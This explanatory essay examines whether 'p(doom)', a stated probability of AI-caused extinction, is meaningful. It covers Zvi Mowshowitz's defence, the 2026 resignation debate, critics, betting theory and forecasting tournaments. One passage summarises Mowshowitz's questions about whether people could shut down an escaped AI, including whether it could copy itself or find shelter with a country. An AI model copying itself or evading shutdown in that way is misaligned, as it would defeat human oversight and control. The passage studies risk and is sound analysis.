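# Is p(doom) a made-up number? Zvi Mowshowitz's defense of stating probabilities

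## What p(doom) is and why critics call it made up

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI researchers have exchanged such numbers for years. Critics say the numbers are made up, since nobody has ever observed such a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, defends stating them as degrees of belief that help people communicate and make decisions.

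The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why on X. Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), reported his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they admit this fear more freely in private than to the press. He accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment science, then publicly backed him and estimated the probability that AI will kill all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

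Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. More senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, but this warning reached more people. Many readers suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon answered that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. That is a fair defense of himself, but not of Hubinger, who stayed. Hubinger had also hedged more than the headlines suggested. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he rated the risk from existing models as "low" and thought the danger would come from future systems that improve themselves.

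Within days, critics attacked the number itself. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. Jake Gold (2026), an engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the figure came from no data, model or observation, and that the public would mistake it for an expert estimate. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the number "a hunch with a percent sign". She wrote that the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on more than a century of safety records, while AI extinction has no such baseline.

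### Harford's column

The economist Tim Harford (2026) makes the charge most clearly in *The problem with P(doom)*. He starts from a BBC interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped found modern AI. Hinton said that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford agrees that nobody knows, and asks what a sensible estimate would even look like.

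He looks for an answer in the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' predictions. Tetlock noticed that many experts speak too vaguely to be held to account. His remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is little use when the forecast is that all humans will die, because nobody would be left to score it if it came true.

Harford sees a partial way round this. Tetlock is part of a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the odds of disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which may provide some information about the larger ones. The project's forecasters give AI less than a 0.5% chance of killing about a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. These figures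 clash with Hubinger's. An AI that kills everyone also kills a billion people, so extinction cannot be more likely than a billion deaths, yet Hubinger gives extinction more than twice the project's 2050 odds in less than half the time.

Most of the column, however, is about what forecasts are for. Some are small talk. Some grab attention, and Harford thinks the sellers of AI have had plenty of it while attention to nuclear war, pandemics and climate change has faded. Others build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster, heavily advertised his successes. A forecast can also protect the forecaster. King Louis XI meant to execute his astrologer and first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer saved himself by replying that he would die three days before the king.

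Harford grants that forecasts can also help people make decisions where data are rich, as with traffic and weather. His last example is a forecast that could have been right and still failed to help. Kees van der Heijden, in a 1996 book on scenario planning, described strategists at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully projected world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford would have had them throw away the graphs and hire a science-fiction writer. He likewise doubts that a "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start the conversations he wants about regulation, jobs, misinformation and how to stop AI from killing everyone.

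The list of motives is the weaker half of this argument. It explains why people make forecasts but not whether the forecasts are any good, since a sincere 10% and an attention-seeking 10% are the same claim about the world. The mainframe story is a stronger objection, because Harford grants that the forecast was accurate and still useless. But it is an objection to relying on a single number more than to using numbers at all. The strategists would have found their problem if they had made more forecasts, one for each type of machine.

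Some people who take the risk seriously also dislike the ritual of trading p(doom) numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would justify shutting down the whole field of AI. Yet it complains of people "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties" and does not claim that the numbers are close to the truth.

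### The term and the numbers

The term probably dates from May 2009, when a programmer named Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, the online forum of the rationalists. This community focuses on clear reasoning and, increasingly, on the dangers of AI. For more than a decade the term remained insiders' shorthand. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two pioneers of neural networks, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI. By that December, the *New York Times* had called it a morbid new statistic sweeping Silicon Valley.

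In the same year, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers more broadly, asking how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The mean was so much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

Public figures' estimates span nearly the whole scale. Herb Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99.99%. Shendruk lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at over 95%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at over 80%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25%. The investor Marc Andreessen has said zero. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers any estimate a wild guess, but he made a probability judgment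 himself when he told his followers that doom was a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

This spread partly reflects real disagreement about AI, but the speakers are also giving odds on different events. Some mean literal extinction, Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. On May 3, 2023, two outlets reported different odds from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) gave his odds that AI would take over and leave many or most humans dead, while a headline in *The Independent* gave 50% as the chance of "doom". The two figures were consistent because they referred to different events. In a breakdown he had posted the week before, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 20%, and the chance that humanity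 would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at roughly 50%.

Retellings also change the deadlines. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which runs to 2036, but Shendruk reported this as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. Lists also leave out the conditions attached to some numbers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, but only for a world in which someone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Hinton gives over 50% on his own reading of the evidence and 10 to 20% once he allows for the opinions of others. The "10–90%" attributed to Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, comes from his statement that he had little sympathy for anyone more confident than that in either direction, so it was hardly an estimate.

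Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made this confusion one of his main complaints about the September debate. He credited Hubinger with at least being clear, since "kill all humans" leaves little room for interpretation. He also called estimating annihilation useless, but then said the probability of complete extinction was too low to be worth discussing, a judgment that is hard to make without at least a rough estimate.

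### Frequencies and credences

Much of the argument depends on which meaning of "probability" is intended. One meaning is frequency, the share of repeated trials in which an event occurs. Suppose a commuter writes in a notebook every morning whether her train is late. If it is late on 30 of 100 mornings, the frequency is 30%, and anyone can check that against her notebook.

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The same commuter, already on the train, wonders whether she locked her front door, and is 90% sure that she did. This morning happened only once, so she can't count how often the door was locked. The door is either locked or not, and the 90% describes how confident she is, given what she remembers. Her confidence affects whether she gets off at the next station.

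P(doom) is a credence, or degree of belief. Hubinger presented his estimate as one with the words "I personally think". Christiano was more explicit that same week, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called the figures "a way of stating my subjective beliefs" and did not claim that a model had produced them.

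The contrast with plane crashes, by itself, shows only that p(doom) is not a frequency. Gold calls the figures subjective credences and accepts that they can help people compare beliefs and revise them when new information arrives. He objects that they rest on little besides prior opinion and judgment. Shendruk similarly writes that no method could help, because there is nothing to plug into the equations. This slightly overstates the case, since Bengio built his 2023 figure of about 20% from parts, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a chance of more than 50% that AI or its users would then turn it against humanity at scale. But the parts were judgments too, so the objection also applies to them.

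### Mowshowitz and the September episode

Zvi Mowshowitz came to probabilities by playing the card game *Magic: The Gathering* professionally and later working as a trader. In both jobs, people act on uncertain beliefs many times a day and lose when those beliefs are wrong. His newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, now consists largely of long weekly roundups of AI news. He is not neutral about AI risk, and in September 2025 he put his own p(doom) at 70%. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* that he expected advanced AI to arrive modestly later than he had thought, but saw more risk in it. He attributed the added risk to American policy on chip exports to China and to the problems that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, creates for alignment.

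Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and favors developing technology as fast as possible. Its followers oppose restraints on AI. They and a number of academics are among the critics who dismiss stated probabilities of catastrophe.

In his roundup for that week, Mowshowitz interpreted the events of September as a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves begin to voice it because others are doing so. He thought the cascade had begun before Coxon resigned and that Coxon greatly intensified it. He welcomed this, writing, "Finally, everyone is actually saying the thing, out loud." He had heard secondhand that many people inside Anthropic believed they had alignment under control. He believed Hubinger was among those who knew they did not and were becoming more outspoken.

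Newport followed up with an op-ed in the *New York Times* that traced the talk of extinction to Yudkowsky and the rationalists and urged readers to filter out their ideas. Mowshowitz complained that Newport never asked whether the arguments were true. The complaint is fair, since where a belief comes from does not settle whether it is correct, but it does not defend any particular percentage.

Elsewhere in the same roundup, Mowshowitz sounds rather like his opponents. He asked whether a prediction that only 20% of cyberattacks in 2027 would involve AI was a joke, and wrote, "The secret of many numbers is some guys just made them up." So he does not think that every stated number deserves respect. He rejected this one because he thought it was far too low, not because he thought nobody should have offered a number.

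### Three charges

"Made up" can stand for at least three accusations, and the September critics moved between them freely.

- The number means nothing. On this view "10%" has no content when it refers to an event that can happen only once, and the speaker might as well have said "blue".
- Nobody can estimate or test it. Here the number has a meaning, but there is no evidence from which to derive it and no way to find out afterwards who was right.
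- It should not guide action. Whatever the number means and wherever it came from, people should not make laws or halt research because of it.

Shendruk's heading is "A meaningless prediction", but her reasons concern missing data and support the charge about estimation. Harford begins with the charge about testing and ends with the one about use. A reply to one charge can leave the others unanswered. An astrologer who announces that a lady of the court will die within a week has made a clear claim without any grounds for it. The mainframe strategists may have had excellent grounds for a projection that didn't help them. Someone can also reject every published p(doom) and still worry about AI. Gold thinks that AI poses serious risks, and that people who work on it may reasonably say so in public and explain how things could go wrong, as long as they leave out the percentage.

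## What the number means and what it communicates

If "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" has no meaning, it hardly matters how people arrived at the figure or what they do because of it. Mowshowitz answers the objection that the figure is meaningless in scattered posts, mostly about other things. He answers as a trader would, by asking what a person would bet.

In June 2024, some critics of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, objected to the liability it might create for developers. This raised the question of what they thought the insurance would cost. Mowshowitz compared asking for a dollar figure to asking for a bet, and called it "a tax on bullshit". A premium depends on how likely the insurer is to pay out, so critics who call AI catastrophe a fantasy should expect cheap cover. If they expect ruinous premiums, they have admitted to a sizeable risk.

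His post that week also reported that LeCun had asked whether SB 1047 would end California's tech industry, and that Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, had offered him 10:1 odds that there would be no large exodus. Risking $10 to win $1 makes sense only for someone at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure of winning. Anyone can understand the offer, even though there were no past exoduses caused by the bill to count.

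Mowshowitz had run into a different problem in December 2023, when he wrote about the founder of e/acc, who posts as Beff Jezos and had just been identified by *Forbes*. By his account, Jezos favored actions that Jezos himself thought would probably kill everyone. If so, Yudkowsky had pointed out, they had no forecast to debate, because both expected the same outcome and Jezos called it good. Mowshowitz cited surveys in which only a small minority of people with "e/acc" in their profiles, perhaps 15%, endorsed this position. At least one reader passed on the reply that Jezos trusts markets to keep AI from exterminating anybody. A p(doom) from Jezos would have shown which account of his views was right, but not whether he thought extinction was bad.

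In the same post, Mowshowitz complained about people who demand to know whether someone is for acceleration or a "doomer" instead of asking a better question. He strongly supports nuclear power and most other technology, so neither label fits him. A percentage at least lets people like him state their view without choosing either label.

In June 2024 he also acknowledged that someone who honestly gives a new model a 1% chance of ending humanity will look foolish the other 99% of the time, and he asked how anyone is supposed to discuss a series of such risks several times a year. If three models a year each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Listeners couldn't calculate that combined risk if the speaker only called each disaster "very unlikely".

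### What a credence commits a person to

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out the theory behind stating beliefs as probabilities. Someone whose credence in an event is 10% regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. She expects to gain if she buys the ticket for less or sells it for more. Someone with a credence of 40% would buy it from her at 25 cents. The percentages therefore have a content that answers like "blue" and "green" would lack, since two people could not use those answers to trade.

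The theory also limits which credences a person can sensibly hold together. Suppose the commuter gives 60% to her train being late tomorrow and 60% to its being on time. By her own standards, $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the train is late, and also for one that pays $1 if it is on time, so she buys both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whatever the train does. If she had given 40% to each, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for $0.80 and collect $1, and she would again lose $0.20. She can avoid a sure loss only if her two credences add up to 100%. Philosophers call credences incoherent when they expose a person to a sure loss, and call the set of bets that produces the loss a Dutch book.

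P(doom) has to fit with other beliefs in the same way. Suppose someone gives 10% to AI killing everyone by 2050 but only 5% to its killing at least a billion people by then. She would pay $0.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if everyone dies, and sell for $0.05 a ticket that pays $1 if at least a billion die. She then loses money whatever happens. If everyone dies, the two payouts cancel and she is down five cents. If at least a billion die but not everyone, she owes $1 and is down $1.05. If fewer than a billion die, neither ticket pays and she is again down five cents.

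Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but a loan avoids this problem. The person who fears doom takes $100 now and repays a larger sum later if humanity is still there. Ignoring interest, the fair repayment is $100 divided by the chance of survival: about $111 for a p(doom) of 10%, $333 for Mowshowitz's 70%, and $2,000 for 95%. People can refuse all such bets, and many sensible people do, but they still have to choose what to do. The commuter who wonders about her front door must either get off the train or stay on it, and she risks something either way.

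### Numbers and words

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is the fullest reply to the charge that such probabilities are meaningless. He notes that critics accept that an expert can sensibly say humans probably won't reach Mars by 2050. Listeners will want to know how unlikely it is. "Very unlikely" describes reaching either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, even though Pluto would take extraordinary luck and Andromeda would take new physics. The expert can keep inventing phrases for finer distinctions and hope everyone reads them the same way, or she can say 5%. "Unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, and a space agency might well act differently depending on which it is.

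A small poll that Mowshowitz reported in June 2024 supports Alexander's point. Rob Bensinger, who works on AI risk, asked people how high p(doom) would have to be for them to call the situation grim. The typical answer was around 50%, but several people thought a few percent was enough. So a reader who hears only that an expert finds things "grim" can't tell whether the expert means 3% or 60%.

Critics answer that giving a figure like 5% means claiming more knowledge than anyone has. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence behind it. He imagines a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process that could be a roulette wheel or an election, with one outcome arbitrarily labeled "heads". The right probability of heads is 50% in all three cases. He points out that ordinary answers don't show the amount of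 evidence either, and that anyone who wants to know about it can ask. If asked whether vaccines cause autism and whether drinking monkey blood does, he would say "no" to both, although dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and only common sense supports the second.

He is right that one figure can't convey both a probability and how much new evidence would change it, but listeners often need to know the second as well. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favored side 90% of the time, and one toss comes up heads. The chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin, but for the biased coin it rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In the same way, two researchers may both put p(doom) at 10%, even though one might move to 40% after a single bad experiment while the other would barely change their estimate.

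Harford began his column by asking why people should not "just make up a number" when the issues get too complicated to keep in mind. Alexander had already rejected the idea that probabilities replace reasoning. He writes that a probability is the result of reasoning, whether that reasoning took hundreds of hours or two seconds. Quoting Bengio's 20% is like mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming. It tells people that an expert in the field found certain arguments convincing and that they might go and read them, though it doesn't prove anything.

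### Coherence and the world

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* concentrates on a gap in the betting argument. A bookmaker can exploit someone who gives 60% to both sides of a question, but not someone who gives 99% to doom and 1% to survival, or the reverse, because both of those assignments are coherent.

The essay contrasts p(doom) with a figure from John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish death records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have exposed the mistake. No such records exist for p(doom), so someone can swap one story about how AI goes wrong for another and move from 5% to 7.5%, and the only check is whether her beliefs are still consistent with each other. The essay argues that defenders who say they are only expressing a degree of belief make the problem worse,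 because a claim that can't be wrong about the world tells nobody anything about it.

The premise that coherence alone doesn't tie a number to anything is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because people also expect a credence to fit the evidence. Cosmos Institute applies this standard itself when it dismisses Andreessen's p(doom) of zero on the ground that nobody can rule out an event whose conditions nobody has tested. Zero is coherent, so the objection must be that it doesn't fit what people know. A report of someone's confidence can also be informative about the world. When a doctor says she is fairly sure a patient has measles, she is describing her own state of mind, but the patient learns something about his rash. How much he learns depends on how good she is at diagnosis.

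The essay has a better argument from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who holds that people must decide what kind of event a one-off event is before they can give it a probability. Extinction by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, as a catastrophe for a species, or as an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different probability. This weakens Alexander's claim that a person who knew nothing should put the chance of AI destroying the world at 50%. That figure is justified for the third coin because he labeled its sides arbitrarily, but doom and survival aren't interchangeable in that way. If the person lists extinction, permanent loss of control and survival as separate outcomes, the same reasoning gives each a probability of one third. Alexander doesn't need the claim, since he thinks nobody is that ignorant. People know that most technologies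 have not destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Hájek's problem makes it hard to choose a probability, but two people who choose different ones still disagree about something.

Alexander and Cosmos also disagree about whether a forecast has to count as a probability to be used like one. Alexander describes Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, giving a 17% chance that Joe Biden would be impeached, and argues that an oil trader would do better with that number than with a random one. If someone insists that it still isn't really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. Cosmos answers that the new name doesn't resolve the dispute. Either the number is a rough heuristic, and people should stop multiplying it by the value of humanity's future, or it is a serious input to policy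 and must meet the standards for one.

Alexander has the better argument about what the number means, because the trader can use it whatever it is called. Alexander then gives a 20% shmrobability to AI destroying humanity before 2100 and asks for it to be treated the same way. But Samotsvety earned trust on questions that had answers within months or years, and no such record supports the 20% figure.

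### Sounding like a measurement

A number can mean one thing to the speaker and another to the audience. Gold contrasts Hubinger's 10%, which people take for an expert estimate, with epidemiologists' figures during the Covid pandemic. The epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology, while Hubinger finished college in 2019 and works in a field with no record of predicting extinctions. Shendruk says the figure makes it sound "like he knows something we don't". In *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, Wright (2026) objects to "subjective hunches" being presented as objective statistics, and adds that company leaders use the figures to portray themselves as the only people who can prevent the disaster.

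Wright's own article is some evidence that the worry is justified. Hubinger had written "I personally think", but Wright left out that qualification and wrote that he "confidently declared" the likelihood. Reporters can make clear that such a figure is an opinion, however. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* told readers that the figure was one man's estimate, not a company forecast, and that such estimates are not measurements.

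Percentages based on real counts can mislead in the same way. In June 2024 Mowshowitz passed on an objection from Colin Fraser, a data scientist, to a paper in which teams of GPT-4 bots exploited previously unknown software flaws 53% of the time. Fraser pointed out that this was 8 cases out of 15, too few to support a percentage. Reporting the counts avoids that problem, and someone stating a credence can do the equivalent by giving a range and their reasons. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, has put his p(doom) anywhere from 5% to 50%, according to Wright, a range few people would mistake for a measurement.

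Gold would rather give the warning without the number. But without a figure, readers can't tell how far he and Hubinger disagree, because he might think the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in twenty.

### What the number leaves out

Yudkowsky wants people to stop exchanging p(doom)s, although he doesn't object to degrees of belief and is usually near the top of lists of famous p(doom)s. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his complaint that he spent two decades telling people not to exchange guesses about when advanced AI would arrive, and they then invented p(doom) and exchanged that instead. He says that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that at parties it works like a "weird astrological sign". He had written that "Numbers should come from numbers" as early as 2008, when he warned against turning vague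 intuitions into figures.

His two main objections are that the probability should be conditional on what people do, and that people with the same number may have very different views of the problem. Suppose Ana thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone if companies race ahead and almost none if governments slow them down, and she is 80% sure that governments will. Her p(doom) is 10%. Ben thinks it's 10% whatever governments do. Ana has a strong reason to push for a slowdown that Ben lacks, yet a list of p(doom) estimates would show the same number for both. One LessWrong writer has met people who, like Ana, give a low figure because they assume humanity will be careful. Those who hear the figure may conclude that there is no need for care.

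Some LessWrong readers reply that almost nobody can change the odds by more than a tiny fraction of a percentage point, so for most people it makes no difference whether the number is conditional on their own actions. That is true of a private citizen, but not of a president or the head of an AI company. The argument also fails for anyone deciding which policy to support, since the policy could matter a great deal even if one person's support doesn't.

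The same writer uses a character called Gloomer to show how a number can hide what a person has learned. Gloomer is pessimistic by temperament and starts at odds of 99 to 1 that humanity is doomed. He then studies a promising safety technique and moves to 9 to 1. His p(doom) is now 90%, which sounds dreadful, but he has found evidence that favors survival by a factor of 11. Someone who started at even odds and accepted that evidence would now be at about 8%. The useful question for Gloomer is what changed his mind. Hubinger gave some of his own reasons in September when, according to Fortune (2026), he added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Readers can argue with those claims more easily than with an estimate of "greater than 10 percent".

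Instead of p(doom), Yudkowsky would ask what minimum policy is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter on the post asked whether he meant a treaty, a regulator's policy or a company's. Another couldn't tell whether a policy that left a 10% risk would count as preventing extinction, which brings probabilities back in. The post's author likes the question but finds it harder to answer than p(doom), and suggests keeping p(doom) in a milder form, with ranges and a separate figure for the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon using present methods.

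*In partial defence of p(doom)*, also on LessWrong, concedes that the number is of little use between two people who know the arguments, but recommends it for everyone else, who may not know how worried the researchers are. The inventor of Gloomer reports that Mowshowitz made a similar case in conversation at LessOnline, a rationalist gathering, granting that the term is vague but saying it is catchy enough to get people thinking about a risk they would otherwise ignore. The inventor answered that p(doom) and silence aren't the only choices.

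Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his show *Doom Debates* for a p(doom), reckons that the answer gives about one bit of information, the amount in a yes or no when both are equally likely. He says that if nearly everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%, he would agree that the question was a dumb meme and that arguing over 30% or 70% wasted time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some give figures like 0.1%, and others get stuck on whether such probabilities make sense at all. If exactly a third of guests fall outside the range, learning whether a guest is inside or outside it gives 0.92 bits, which is close to his estimate.

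His example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants strict limits on AI, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who opposes them. Shapira thought the debate became much clearer once Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. He believes that this gap explains most of their disagreement about policy. Their policy views might also partly explain the gap, since people who dislike a policy have a reason to play down the danger it addresses. Either way, the audience then knew that the two men disagreed about the size of the danger, and could ask each why.

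## Whether the number can be estimated or tested

Tegmark's figure and Ball's can't both be close to the truth, and an outsider who wants to choose between them has to ask where the figures came from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that the figures have no reliable source. They largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities to one-off events, but they think nobody can justify any particular figure for AI catastrophe to a person who doubts it. A forecaster could try counting similar past cases, reasoning from a trusted model of how the event comes about, or asking people to trust her judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail.

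### Past cases and models

Insurers estimate how likely a driver is to crash by counting past accidents among similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city. Forecasters call such a group a reference class. There is never one correct class, but Narayanan and Kapoor reckon that for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Reference classes are harder to find in politics. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

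For AI catastrophe, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They admit that this case differs from the Greek one only in degree. The reference classes for AI fit badly, so Hájek's problem of how to classify the event remains.

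A good model can make up for missing cases. No one has seen an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can still estimate the odds of one. Data on thousands of small impacts show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises, and scientists can extend that trend to larger ones. They then use data from nuclear tests, with some physics, to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture around the world.

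Nobody has an equivalent curve for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must perform about as many calculations as a human brain, and then estimating that number. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the resulting AI. Bengio's calculation has the same weakness, because he multiplies one guess by another and has no data to determine either.

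### Judgment without precedent

The remaining option is judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who relies on it still needs evidence from past cases or a model, and merely avoids explaining how she used it. If she has neither, they argue, she is making up a number. Shapira replied in an episode of his show Doom Debates, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024). He accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that people should hold credences and revise them as evidence comes in. The accusation is too strong, since they accept credences about unique events but deny that anyone else has a reason to adopt a forecaster's credence about doom.

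Forecasters have sometimes done well using judgment, without a formula or a clear reference class. In December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and to 70% by February 11, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on February 24. These forecasters did, however, have the advantage of watching an army gather at a border and learning within weeks whether it would invade.

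Mowshowitz reasons forward from a situation instead of looking for a precedent. *The Crux List*, which he published in 2023, consists of hundreds of questions that could change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Many concern how likely an outcome is under some condition. He warns that people often arrive at such questions through hopeful thinking, starting from an ending in which humanity survives and working backward to find a route to it. He writes that someone who wants to figure out the future would usually do better to take the scenario and ask, "What happens?"

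Mowshowitz questions the common reply that people could always switch off an AI that escaped their control. He asks when anyone would notice the escape, how widely the news would spread, and whether the AI could copy itself. He also asks whether it would depend on a few cloud services that someone could shut off, whether some country would shelter it, and how long people would tolerate losing the internet if that was the only way to stop it. A forecaster who assumed that people would switch it off might never have considered most of these questions. After considering them, she may still conclude that people would succeed, but she will have reasons that someone else can examine.

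This meets part of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand, because it gives a skeptic an explanation to challenge. It doesn't meet the rest, because Mowshowitz provides no rule for turning hundreds of answers into 70% rather than 30%. He says that the dispute can't be reduced to a few central questions and that the questions affect one another in complicated ways. He also doubts that a single probability of doom is the right thing to estimate. In a Twitter thread of 20 concrete futures, most drew strong disagreement about whether they counted as catastrophes, and he thinks it would be more correct to give each future a relative value than to sort them into doom and not doom.

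A LessWrong reply, *re the crux list*, takes the length of the list as evidence that p(doom) depends on details that people mostly can't know in advance, and recommends deferring more to people with hands-on experience of AI. That advice doesn't narrow the range of estimates much, because Hubinger and LeCun have both worked on AI for years and still disagree about doom.

Still, a forecaster may be able to predict an outcome without knowing the details. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. A human opponent can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. By this argument, a smarter AI is also harder to predict step by step but more certain to reach its goal. The comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence would probably achieve its goals, but it doesn't show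 what those goals would be. People know that Stockfish tries to win because they have watched it play many games and because programmers built it to win. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether a future AI would aim at anything that kills people.

### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt to pool people's judgment was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other relevant subjects, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts and could earn money by persuading one another.

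The organizers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Estimates also varied widely within groups. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

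The organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. Researchers had tested this method on questions such as the effects of Covid policies and found that it worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it works here. The method depends on people getting closer to the truth when they try harder, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there is too little evidence about AI catastrophe for effort to help. They also point out that anyone entering a future tournament could start from the published medians.

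Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found that participants' views converged very little after months of argument and millions of words, and that the widest gap was over AI. They called it a puzzle that people with money at stake did not move closer together. Some of the debate may have been thin. One participant recalled that only about a third of his group joined in, and that one member thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world.

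A smaller study in April and May 2023 had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, look for the sources of their disagreement. Much of it came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. The groups were closer on the long run, since both thought AI might eventually do humanity great harm. But after weeks of sharing evidence, most participants were about as far apart as when they began. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the groups should have moved closer together if their numbers had followed mainly from evidence.

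Narayanan and Kapoor go further and suspect that the estimates are too high. They argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and that forecasting attracts many people who already worry about existential risk. Both points are plausible. But Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI should carry the burden of proof. That principle is about who has to justify a policy, so it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

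### Accuracy on AI progress

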